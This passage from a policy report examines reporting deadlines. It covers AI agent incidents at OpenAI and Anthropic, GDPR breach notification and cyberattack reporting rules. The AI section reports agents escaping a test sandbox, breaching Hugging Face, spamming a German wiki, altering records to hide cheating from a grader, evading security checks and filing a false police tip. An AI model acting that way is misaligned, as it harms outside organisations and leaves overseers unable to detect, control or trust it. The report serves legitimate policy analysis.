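These accounts are compatible. OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's post, learned of its agents' misbehaviour from its own alert, and connected the two by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. It publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. GovAI reports that OpenAI also notified the EU authorities, but doesn't give a date.

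The dates on which OpenAI noticed each warning come largely from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, did an outside review, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that it covered only 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the May sighting and the 19 July alert. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the problem.

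### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site about programming. Fortune (2026) took these figures from a report by independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective. According to Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, the agents began posting on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what looked like spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, and stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down. A final burst of activity followed on 1 and 2 July.

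A moderator noticed the agents within nine days but worked for neither OpenAI nor a regulator and had no easy way to tell whose agents they were.

OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after Reuters linked the company to it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks, and that no monitoring in place had caught the activity. Both could be true if OpenAI came across the wiki while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face breach.

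The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report about the wiki. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned remedies. He would not say when OpenAI sent this one. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 of the AI Act requires.

### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

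The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. PBS reported that a review of more than 141,000 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had compromised other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic found it about three months late, and only after another company's disclosure.

Anthropic later found less serious incidents. Its models had submitted one US visa application in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The forms were incomplete, and the State Department had processed none of them when Anthropic discovered the problem.

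The false tip is the incident with the best-documented dates. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a police site for unsolved murders. On 18 July it filled in the site's tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published an account on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

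### Where the time went

The table applies the four intervals to these episodes. The first two rows both cover the Hugging Face breach, the first measured from the agents' earliest unintended internet access and the second from the intrusion. Recognition here means the point when the company understood what had happened, since it is doubtful that any law made these events reportable.

| Episode | Occurrence | Detection | Recognition | First known report | Total |
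|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, from first internet access | 26 May | Late May | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 56 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 19 July, by OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 days |
| German wiki | 24 May | 2 June, by a moderator; OpenAI's date unknown | Unknown | 5 September, to the public; EU report undated | 104 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 28 September or later | 7 October, to the police | 81 days |

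In the police tip case, detection took 72 of the 81 days, which fits the earlier suggestion that detection is the longest interval for AI. At OpenAI, the longest delay came between detection and recognition. Somebody noticed almost immediately that agents were on the internet, but the company took another eight weeks to understand how far the problem had spread. Better monitoring alone would not have fixed this, because the monitoring did produce alerts, but people judged them minor.

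OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company now plans to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, and who decides whether to pause a test or notify an affected party. Of the measures that followed the breach, this one most directly addresses the stage where OpenAI lost the most time.

### Whether any law required a report

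Only one of the three state AI laws, California's, was in force. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Most of the law's categories did not apply because nobody had died or been injured.

The remaining category, deception of the developer, is the only one that requires no harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The Institute for Law and AI's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reads the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack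 on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since nothing public in July showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence published on 26 August makes deception more plausible. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from an automated grader. TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that METR and Redwood Research found the agents evading automated security checks at both companies. Snow had given the state's view 16 days before either finding appeared.

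The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. California's conclusion therefore remains defensible, though it is less obviously correct than it looked in August.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the definition is circular, because a company often has to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased, yet a report is meant to start such an investigation. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law at all.

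Other US laws imposed no general duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Securities rules apply to public companies whose investors would consider an incident material, and state breach laws apply when certain personal information leaks. Hugging Face, as the hacked company, had to consider its own breach duties, but these did not require OpenAI to explain what its agents had done.

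In the EU, the dispute is over whether reporting duties cover unreleased models. TNW points out that Article 55 duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, while the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype. The argument that these duties did not apply is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, because OpenAI did not describe it as internal-only. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If a provider's next breach involves only an unreleased model, it will have a better argument for not reporting it, even though companies often test such models with fewer safeguards.

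None of the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice clearly applies to the wiki incident. They cover serious harm, disruption or security breaches, and TNW notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and neither it nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

The visa forms and the police tip seem to fall outside all of these duties. They caused no injury or disruption. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

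### What a fixed deadline would have changed

Suppose a law had clearly covered these events. The due date would have depended mainly on which moment counted as awareness.

| Assumed moment of awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees internet access, about 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Security alert, 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| OpenAI finds the compromised server, 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
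| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face, 20 July | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |
| Wiki activity stops, 22 June | 23 June | 25 June | 7 July |
| Anthropic finds the police tip, 28 September | 29 September | 1 October | 13 October |

For OpenAI and Hugging Face, replacing a 15-day limit with a 24-hour one would have brought the report forward by 14 days. Starting the 72-hour limit in May instead of on 20 July would have brought it forward by 55 days.

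If awareness began on 20 July, a deadline would have changed almost nothing. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day, well inside the 72-hour and 15-day limits and close to the 24-hour one. If awareness began on 5 July, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the intrusion. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended.

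A report on 8 July might not have prevented anything. OpenAI already had everything it could have reported, and it had restarted the tests. An official with no deadline for reading the report might have opened it after the weekend of 11 July, when the agents had already finished. Even a 24-hour limit would have been too long once the intrusion began, since much of the damage took less than 13 hours.

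Preparing the report might have helped more. Someone would have had to ask what the agents had been doing and whether anything similar had happened before, and the team that saw the message board in May could have answered. A legal duty would also have made it harder for on-call staff to settle the matter alone. No direct evidence shows that a deadline has this effect inside AI companies, but that effect would have addressed a failure that OpenAI describes.

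Starting the 72-hour clock at alerts like the one on 27 June could also easily bury the few reports that mattered. That alert was for an unusual scan of a research network, and a large company may see many like it. The server compromise of 5 July is a better candidate for a trigger, because by then responders had established that agents had taken control of something they were not supposed to control.

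The table's date for the wiki relies on Willison's guess that OpenAI stopped the agents on 22 June. If someone at the company stopped them knowing what the agents were doing, a 72-hour deadline would have produced a report on 25 June, 16 days before the Hugging Face intrusion. That might have given regulators time to ask about agents communicating with one another. But if OpenAI discovered the wiki only in August, even a prompt report would have arrived more than a month after the last edit.

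Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it. A 24-hour limit would have brought that notice forward by eight days and a 72-hour limit by six, while a 15-day limit would have allowed six more days. None of these limits would have shortened the 72 days before the discovery, when detectives would have wasted time on the tip if they had taken it seriously.

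AI reporting laws require reports to government agencies, but the organisations best placed to act were Hugging Face, which could replace its credentials, and the police, who could discard the tip. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. A legal duty to notify affected organisations could have a much shorter deadline than a report to a regulator, because the notice would need to include little more than what the agent did and when.

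### The responses

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement at the White House to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding". The administration changed its approach after Anthropic disclosed the incidents involving government websites. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), the White House's new AI task force told companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported the demand on 9 October, ten days after the signing.

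Unlike a 24-hour deadline, a requirement to report "immediately" sets no fixed time limit, and it still needs a defined starting point. Anthropic could argue that it acted immediately after confirming what its models had done, while the Philadelphia police could count from July. A demand from the White House also does not create a penalty by itself. To fine a company for a late report, the government would need a law authorising the fine, and Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal reporting duty a month earlier.

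OpenAI responded to the wiki incident by calling for common standards. According to PYMNTS, it said the industry had none for disclosing unintended behaviour by models, and promised a framework within weeks. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this lacked independent confirmation. Most of the finds were small, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. A framework with a threshold of measurable damage would leave out nearly all of them, including the wiki. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and faces no fine for missing a deadline it set itself.

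GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations on 18 September, none of which would shorten reporting deadlines. Two would extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such rules, OpenAI could not have relied on its main model being unreleased. Two others would make incidents easier to reconstruct by requiring companies to preserve certain data and making it easier to tell which developer's agents are responsible. Better attribution might have let the wiki's moderator contact OpenAI in early June.

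GovAI's remaining three recommendations are independent investigations of serious cases, a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and a duty to plan and carry out repairs and share the lessons. An investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept the limits that METR and Redwood Research agreed to, and could have asked who at OpenAI knew about the internet access in May.

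Arnold and Llerena argue that a few of the most severe incidents need a rapid response, but that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow more relaxed deadlines. Where a full report would distract from containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first, with the details due once the incident was over, or earlier if officials asked for them.

The timing of OpenAI's own disclosures supports this division. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of making the connection, but took another 36 days, until 26 August, to publish a full technical account. Early details were also unreliable. In July, for example, KQED repeated a report that three models had attacked Hugging Face, but the technical report identifies two. OpenAI would have had to guess at the root cause if a law had required it within 72 hours.

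The case for relaxed deadlines is weaker for the first notice. Agents were still extending their control over OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the company did not shut down all work with the models involved until later that month. An incident like this can look finished when it isn't. A notice with the date, the systems affected and a contact's name would take an hour to write, and officials could then decide whether to wait for the other details.

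### Candour and legal exposure

OpenAI's disclosure had legal consequences. Fifteen states told the company to preserve its documents, and weeks later California's attorney general announced an investigation and Alabama's sent a subpoena. An AI safety group also sued. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. As KQED noted, in July OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Others may also have had incidents to disclose, and Meta later reported some of its own.

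Silence from OpenAI would have harmed safety, because Anthropic found its three intrusions after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. This is the clearest example in 2026 of a report changing what another company did, and no legal deadline required the disclosure. If OpenAI had disclosed the internet access in May, other developers might have begun their reviews before the summer.

The incidents give only limited support for relying on voluntary disclosure. In both OpenAI cases, outsiders already held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had seen the name of an OpenAI server, and independent researchers had documented the wiki. Anthropic's record is more encouraging, since it found the police tip in its own files and reported it when the police did not know that a model had written it. But Anthropic is only one company, and its disclosure drew public criticism from the police and a new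 demand from the White House.

Mandatory reporting would put candid and secretive companies on a more equal footing, but it would also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. If the deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident, a developer that never reviews its 141,000 test runs has nothing to report from them. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments, which companies may skip or do less carefully if a bad result creates a duty to report. A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents and keep the records.

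Legal protection for companies that report promptly would reduce their incentive to avoid discovering incidents, but it could also shield negligence. Broad immunity might prevent a court considering Hugging Face's losses from asking why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after three warnings. Lawmakers could instead protect only the report, so that nobody could use its text against the company, while leaving the underlying logs and decisions open to investigators and courts. If the protection applied only to reports filed on time, companies would have a reason to meet the deadline beyond avoiding a fine.

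Penalties for inaccurate reports can delay reporting. TNW notes that the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models for supplying incomplete information, so a cautious lawyer might hold the first report until every detail is certain. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating the first notice as provisional and penalising a company only if it knowingly misleads them or fails to correct an error it has found.

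## The GDPR's 72 hours for reporting personal data breaches

Organisations in the EU have had 72 hours to report a breach of personal data since the GDPR took effect in May 2018. New York, Illinois and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act later chose the same period for AI incidents. Eight years of breach reports therefore give some idea of what a 72-hour rule for AI might achieve. The GDPR has produced many reports, but there is little evidence that the short deadline itself protects people. The EU is now negotiating changes that would probably lengthen the deadline and cut the number of reports.

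### What Articles 33 and 34 require

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The cause can be an accident, such as sending a letter with medical results to the wrong address. A ransomware attack that locks a hospital out of its records also counts, even if the attackers copied nothing.

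Article 33 requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify its national data protection authority of a breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, but it must keep an internal record of every breach, which the authority can inspect. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

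The report must cover the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences, the measures taken and a contact's name. A controller that doesn't have all of this yet can send it in phases. Later phases have no fixed deadlines, unlike the updates and final reports under the EU's Code of Practice for AI. A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must give its reasons, and because the limit applies only "where feasible", a good reason can excuse the delay.

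Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people whose data was exposed only if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them, such as fraud. It must do so "without undue delay", but there is no limit in hours. The controller doesn't have to tell them if encryption made the data unreadable or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough. The fixed deadline therefore applies only to notifying the regulator, although the victims are usually the ones who need to change a password or cancel a card.

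The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says in its *Guidelines 9/2022* that a controller is aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. If an employee loses an unencrypted USB stick, the 72 hours start when the company realises that the stick is gone, even if nobody can tell whether a stranger has read it. If a company sees signs of an intruder on its network, it may first investigate briefly, and the 72 hours start when it confirms that the intruder reached personal data. If a contractor handles the data, the controller normally becomes aware when the contractor tells it about the breach.

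The Board expects controllers to have ways of detecting breaches and to begin investigating promptly, which makes it riskier to postpone the deadline by not looking. But the Board sets no maximum length for the investigation. Under the guidelines, controllers also face no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise reporting a doubtful case, since failing to report can lead to a fine.

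### The reports and what regulators did with them

The law firm DLA Piper publishes a yearly count of breach notifications in the EU and several other European countries, including the UK. Organisations filed an average of 247 a day in the GDPR's first eight months, 331 a day in the year to January 2021 and 443 a day, or about 162,000 in total, in the year to January 2026. The increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or more caution, and the count alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

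Regulators complained of over-reporting within months of the GDPR taking effect. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, then deputy commissioner at the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to the ICO that the incident did not need to be reported. Dipple-Johnstone also criticised incomplete reports and reminded companies that the 72 hours were not working hours.

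Most breach reports to the ICO in the GDPR's first year seem to have led to little action. The ICO received about 14,000 reports, compared with about 3,300 the year before, and closed more than 12,000. Only about 17.5 per cent of the closed cases required the organisation to take further action, and fewer than 0.5 per cent ended in an improvement plan or a fine. Some of the other reports may still have been useful, because a company that has to describe a breach to a regulator may fix the cause before the regulator asks. Many probably concerned minor breaches. In Ireland, about half of the breaches that organisations reported in 2024 came from letters and emails sent to the wrong person.

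The number of late reports is harder to establish, because DLA Piper's count does not separate them from punctual ones. The UK kept the 72-hour rule after Brexit, and its regulator, the ICO, sorts incident data by the time each organisation took to report. A substantial minority of these reports arrive after the limit. Some of them are not violations, because the organisations had good reasons for the delay.

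Most of the delay in handling a data breach can come before anyone detects it, as with Anthropic's false police tip. In 2018 attackers were inside British Airways' systems for 75 days, from 22 June until 5 September, when an outsider alerted the airline. British Airways notified the ICO the next day, well within the 72-hour limit. The report led to a £20 million fine for poor security, but the ICO did not impose it until October 2020.

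### Fines for late reports

The Irish Data Protection Commission's case against Twitter depended on when the 72 hours began. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' protected tweets public, and a researcher reported it through the company's bug bounty scheme in late December 2018. By 3 January 2019, lawyers at Twitter's US company had decided to treat the bug as an incident, but staff failed to bring in the data protection officer. Twitter's Irish company, which was the controller, learned of the bug on 7 January and notified the Commission on 8 January.

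The report was on time if the 72 hours began on 7 January. The Commission decided that the Irish company should have known of the breach by 3 January at the latest, which made the report due on 6 January and about two days late. In December 2020 it fined Twitter €450,000 for the delay and for poor records of the breach. If regulators read AI laws in the same way, a company could not easily excuse a late report on the grounds that one team had failed to tell another, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

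Booking.com's delay was much longer, at 22 days past the deadline. Criminals phoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and tricked them into revealing their login details for the company's system. This gave the criminals access to the data of 4,109 customers, including the card details of 283. The Dutch authority found that Booking.com had learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and should have reported it by 16 January. The company did not tell customers until 4 February, so for about three weeks they did not know that a caller who could quote their hotel booking might be a thief. It reported the breach to the authority on 7 February, and the authority fined it €475,000.

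These fines are small for companies of this size. Booking.com's fine was less than 0.01 per cent of its parent group's 2019 revenue of about $15 billion. A larger Irish case shows that most of the financial pressure comes from the GDPR's rules on system design rather than its rules on notification. In December 2024 the Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that exposed about 29 million Facebook accounts. Of this, €8 million was for leaving required information out of the notification and €3 million was for inadequate records. The other €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the design of the system.

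### Whether breach reporting reduces harm

The best evidence comes from the United States, where states adopted breach notification laws at different times, starting with California in 2003. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) treated this staggered adoption as a natural experiment. Using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they compared changes in the complaint rate between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet done so. Their model allowed for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

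The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. This modest estimate is somewhat fragile, since an earlier version of the paper, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The data also leave out the many victims who never complain to the Commission. A breach notice may prompt some victims to complain who otherwise would not have, which would hide part of any benefit.

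Later studies broadly support a small effect and suggest that it depends on how the law is designed. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), using data from 2005 to 2017, found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. Kesari (2023) linked reports to state attorneys general with a fall of about 10 per cent in complaints. The same study found that a basic duty to tell consumers had little effect, and that laws with no exemption for low-risk breaches increased complaints by about 4 per cent. One possible explanation is that people who receive many trivial notices stop reading them.

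None of these studies isolates the effect of a short deadline. Most of the early state laws had no fixed limit and required notice without unreasonable delay, so the 6.1 per cent mostly reflects having to notify at all. A shorter deadline would help if the laws work by prompting victims to freeze their credit or change their passwords, because every day of delay gives thieves more time. It would add little if the laws work by making companies improve their security to avoid an embarrassing notice, since companies have the same reason to do that whether the notice is due in three days or thirty.

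Kesari's result for reports to attorneys general fits the deterrence explanation better, since state officials cannot take protective steps for victims, such as cancelling their credit cards. The GDPR's 72-hour limit also applies to notice given to officials. This weakens the case for the limit as a way of protecting victims, although a short limit may still help an authority that wants to order a controller to warn people. Researchers may soon be able to test the effect of a fixed deadline on identity theft directly. New York set a 30-day limit for notifying consumers in December 2024, and California's 30-day limit took effect in January 2026, so both could be compared with states that still have no fixed limit.

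### The proposed changes

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and technology laws. It would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 and require them to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk. It would also introduce a common template for reports and a single online entry point, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run.

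| Controller's assessment of the breach | Current GDPR | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | Internal record only | Internal record only |
| Some risk, but not high | Authority within 72 hours | Internal record only |
| High risk | Authority within 72 hours; affected people without undue delay | Authority within 96 hours; affected people without undue delay |

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains that the entry point is meant to let a company "report once" and have the system pass the information to every authority entitled to it. One cyberattack can now trigger reports under the GDPR and separate EU laws on cybersecurity and financial services. According to Conventus Law, the proposal would also repeal the breach notification rules in the ePrivacy Directive, so that telecoms companies no longer face an overlapping duty.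 Until the entry point exists, controllers would keep reporting directly to their data protection authority.

The Commission expects the whole package to save at least €1 billion a year. That figure also covers changes to cookie banners, data sharing and other matters, so it gives little idea of how much the breach reporting changes would save.

### The longer deadline

Extending the limit from 72 to 96 hours would matter most at weekends. A company that discovers a breach at 6 p.m. on a Friday must currently report it by 6 p.m. on Monday, which leaves it one working day. With 96 hours, it would have until 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The main drawback is that the authority would have a day less to intervene, for instance by ordering the company to warn its customers.

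Both the benefit and the cost look small. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) welcomed the change but expected it to make "very little difference for most companies", because a first report will contain only general information either way, with details to follow. The extra day would not have saved either of the companies above from a fine for lateness, since Twitter's report would still have been about a day late and Booking.com's 21 days late.

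### The higher threshold

Raising the threshold would change much more, because it would end the duty to report a whole class of breaches. The ICO's first-year figures support the change, since an office that reviews thousands of minor cases has less time for the serious ones. Kesari's finding on low-risk breaches supports it too, though it comes from laws that also require notices to consumers. A single threshold would also be simpler for companies, which could use one risk assessment to decide whether to notify both the authority and the people affected.

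The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Their support carries weight because their members read the breach reports and because they strongly opposed other parts of the package, such as a narrower definition of personal data.

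The drawback is that the company would decide, based on its own risk assessment, whether anyone outside it hears of a breach. Today, a company that wrongly rates a serious breach as moderate must still report it, and the authority can correct the mistake and order the company to warn people. Under the proposal, the same mistake would leave both the authority and the victims uninformed. The company would have to keep a record of the breach, but the authority would see that record only if it had reason to ask.

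Authorities could also miss patterns. Suppose 40 dental practices that use the same booking software each discover a small leak of appointment data. Each practice might reasonably rate its leak as moderate. If all 40 report, the authority can trace the problem to the supplier, but under the higher threshold it might receive no reports. The same problem could arise with AI incidents if many companies use one model and each sees only a minor fault.

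Clear guidance could reduce the number of wrong assessments. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, circulated a draft in May that would have the European Data Protection Board publish one list of circumstances likely to create a high risk and another of circumstances not likely to. The Board would review both lists at least every three years. Controllers would still have to assess each breach individually, and they could not use the absence of a list to justify not reporting a breach.

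The Board would also publish the common template within nine months of the new rules taking effect. This is the least controversial change and could be one of the more useful ones. If the template recorded when each breach began, when someone noticed it and when the controller became aware of it, regulators could compare delays across the EU.

### The single entry point

The Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France argued in a joint paper, cited in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), that a single entry point for reports would not adequately address the differences between EU reporting rules. A company would fill in its forms in one place but still have to work out which laws applied, what each authority wanted and when each report was due. The six countries preferred to harmonise the rules and give companies one place to find information about them.

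The member states largely adopted this approach. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that their position would give each country a national entry point, with an information point at EU level and provisions for more uniform and cross-border notification. National portals would avoid collecting reports about security weaknesses from across the EU in one database that would attract attackers. But a company operating in ten countries could still have to report some incidents through ten portals. Denmark said in written comments to the Council of the EU that it would have preferred a stronger simplification mandate.

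### The negotiations as of December 2026

The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The May draft appears to have restored the 72-hour limit, but the October text proposes 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl describes Germany's objections to the cookie rules and does not suggest that breach reporting was the reason for the votes.

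Parliament has not yet agreed a position, and negotiations between the two institutions cannot start until it does. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on data protection and online privacy. In October, Rudl expected a position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful because disputes within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, have since led it to pause its talks, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. For now, controllers must report even breaches that pose only a moderate risk within 72 hours.

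## Deadlines for reporting cyberattacks and exploited software flaws

Cyberattacks must often be reported within 72 hours, the GDPR's limit, or sooner, and many of the reports go to agencies that can warn other targets while an attack is still spreading. Three sets of rules differ in who receives the report and when the deadline starts running. A US law on critical infrastructure, not yet in effect for companies, requires reports to a security agency. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, requires listed companies to tell investors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws to national response teams. Only the SEC's rule has been in effect long enough to have a track record, and companies' filings under it have been quick but vague.

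The table shows the range of first deadlines. Of the EU's two laws, the NIS2 Directive covers essential services such as energy and healthcare, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms.

| Rule | Clock start | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Classification of the incident as major | 4 hours, and within 24 hours of awareness unless the classification comes later | Financial supervisor |
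| India's 2022 directions | Noticing the incident | 6 hours | National response team |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | National response team or other authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rule | Learning of a flaw | 48 hours | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
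| US critical infrastructure law, not yet in effect | Reasonable belief, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| SEC rule | Judgement that the incident is material | 4 business days | Investors, through a public filing |

DORA's two time limits only partly fix the problem with deadlines that start when an incident is recognized. A bank that classifies an incident as major within 24 hours of becoming aware of it must report it within four hours of classifying it, and before those 24 hours end. If the bank classifies the incident later than that, it has four hours from the classification, so classifying late still delays the report.

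### The US critical infrastructure law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. It will require organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, finance and healthcare, to report qualifying cyber incidents and ransom payments to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

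CISA is more than a year late in issuing its final rule, which the law required by October 2025. It moved its target to May 2026 and later to September (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November. Part of the delay came from a lapse in government funding, which led CISA to postpone its spring meetings with industry until June. The law also set no penalty for missing the deadline.

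An outsider can check the deadline for reporting a ransom payment more easily than the one that starts when a company reasonably believes an attack has occurred. Reasonable belief depends on what the company's staff knew and when, as it does in the AI laws that use the same words. A ransom payment must be reported within 24 hours, and it has an exact time, which the payer knows and a blockchain may record. The company makes the payment itself, so it doesn't have to detect or recognise anything before the deadline starts to run.

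Reporting a payment early can also help investigators recover the money. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, paid hackers about $4.4 million in bitcoin. It had told the FBI of the attack early on, and investigators traced the payment and announced a month later that they had seized about $2.3 million of it. This is a single case, and Colonial contacted the FBI without a 24-hour rule requiring it to.

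For other incidents, reports mainly serve to warn people. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official whom Mascellino quotes, said the agency uses them to identify new campaigns and alert potential targets. In 2023, CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations where intruders had broken in but had not yet encrypted files. Those warnings relied largely on tips from security researchers, so they show that fast information can help, but not that a legal deadline would supply it.

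CIRCIA also sets a deadline for the agency that receives reports, which the state AI laws do not. CISA will have to share the information with certain other federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it. That does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. CISA itself was short of staff in September, when it was reportedly about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

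Companies will have a legal reason to report before CISA asks. According to Poireault, the law exempts reports from public records requests and bars their use as evidence in enforcement actions. This protection does not cover the incident itself or answers that CISA has to obtain by subpoena. A company that stays silent could also be referred to the Department of Justice or, if it is a federal contractor, to the officials who can bar it from government work. This design is close to the limited protection that would suit AI incident reports.

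### Who would have to report

CISA's 2024 proposal would cover any organisation in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business under federal limits. It would also cover certain others whatever their size, such as some hospitals, for about 316,000 organisations in total. One of the sectors is commercial facilities, so a large hotel company could have the same duty as an electricity supplier.

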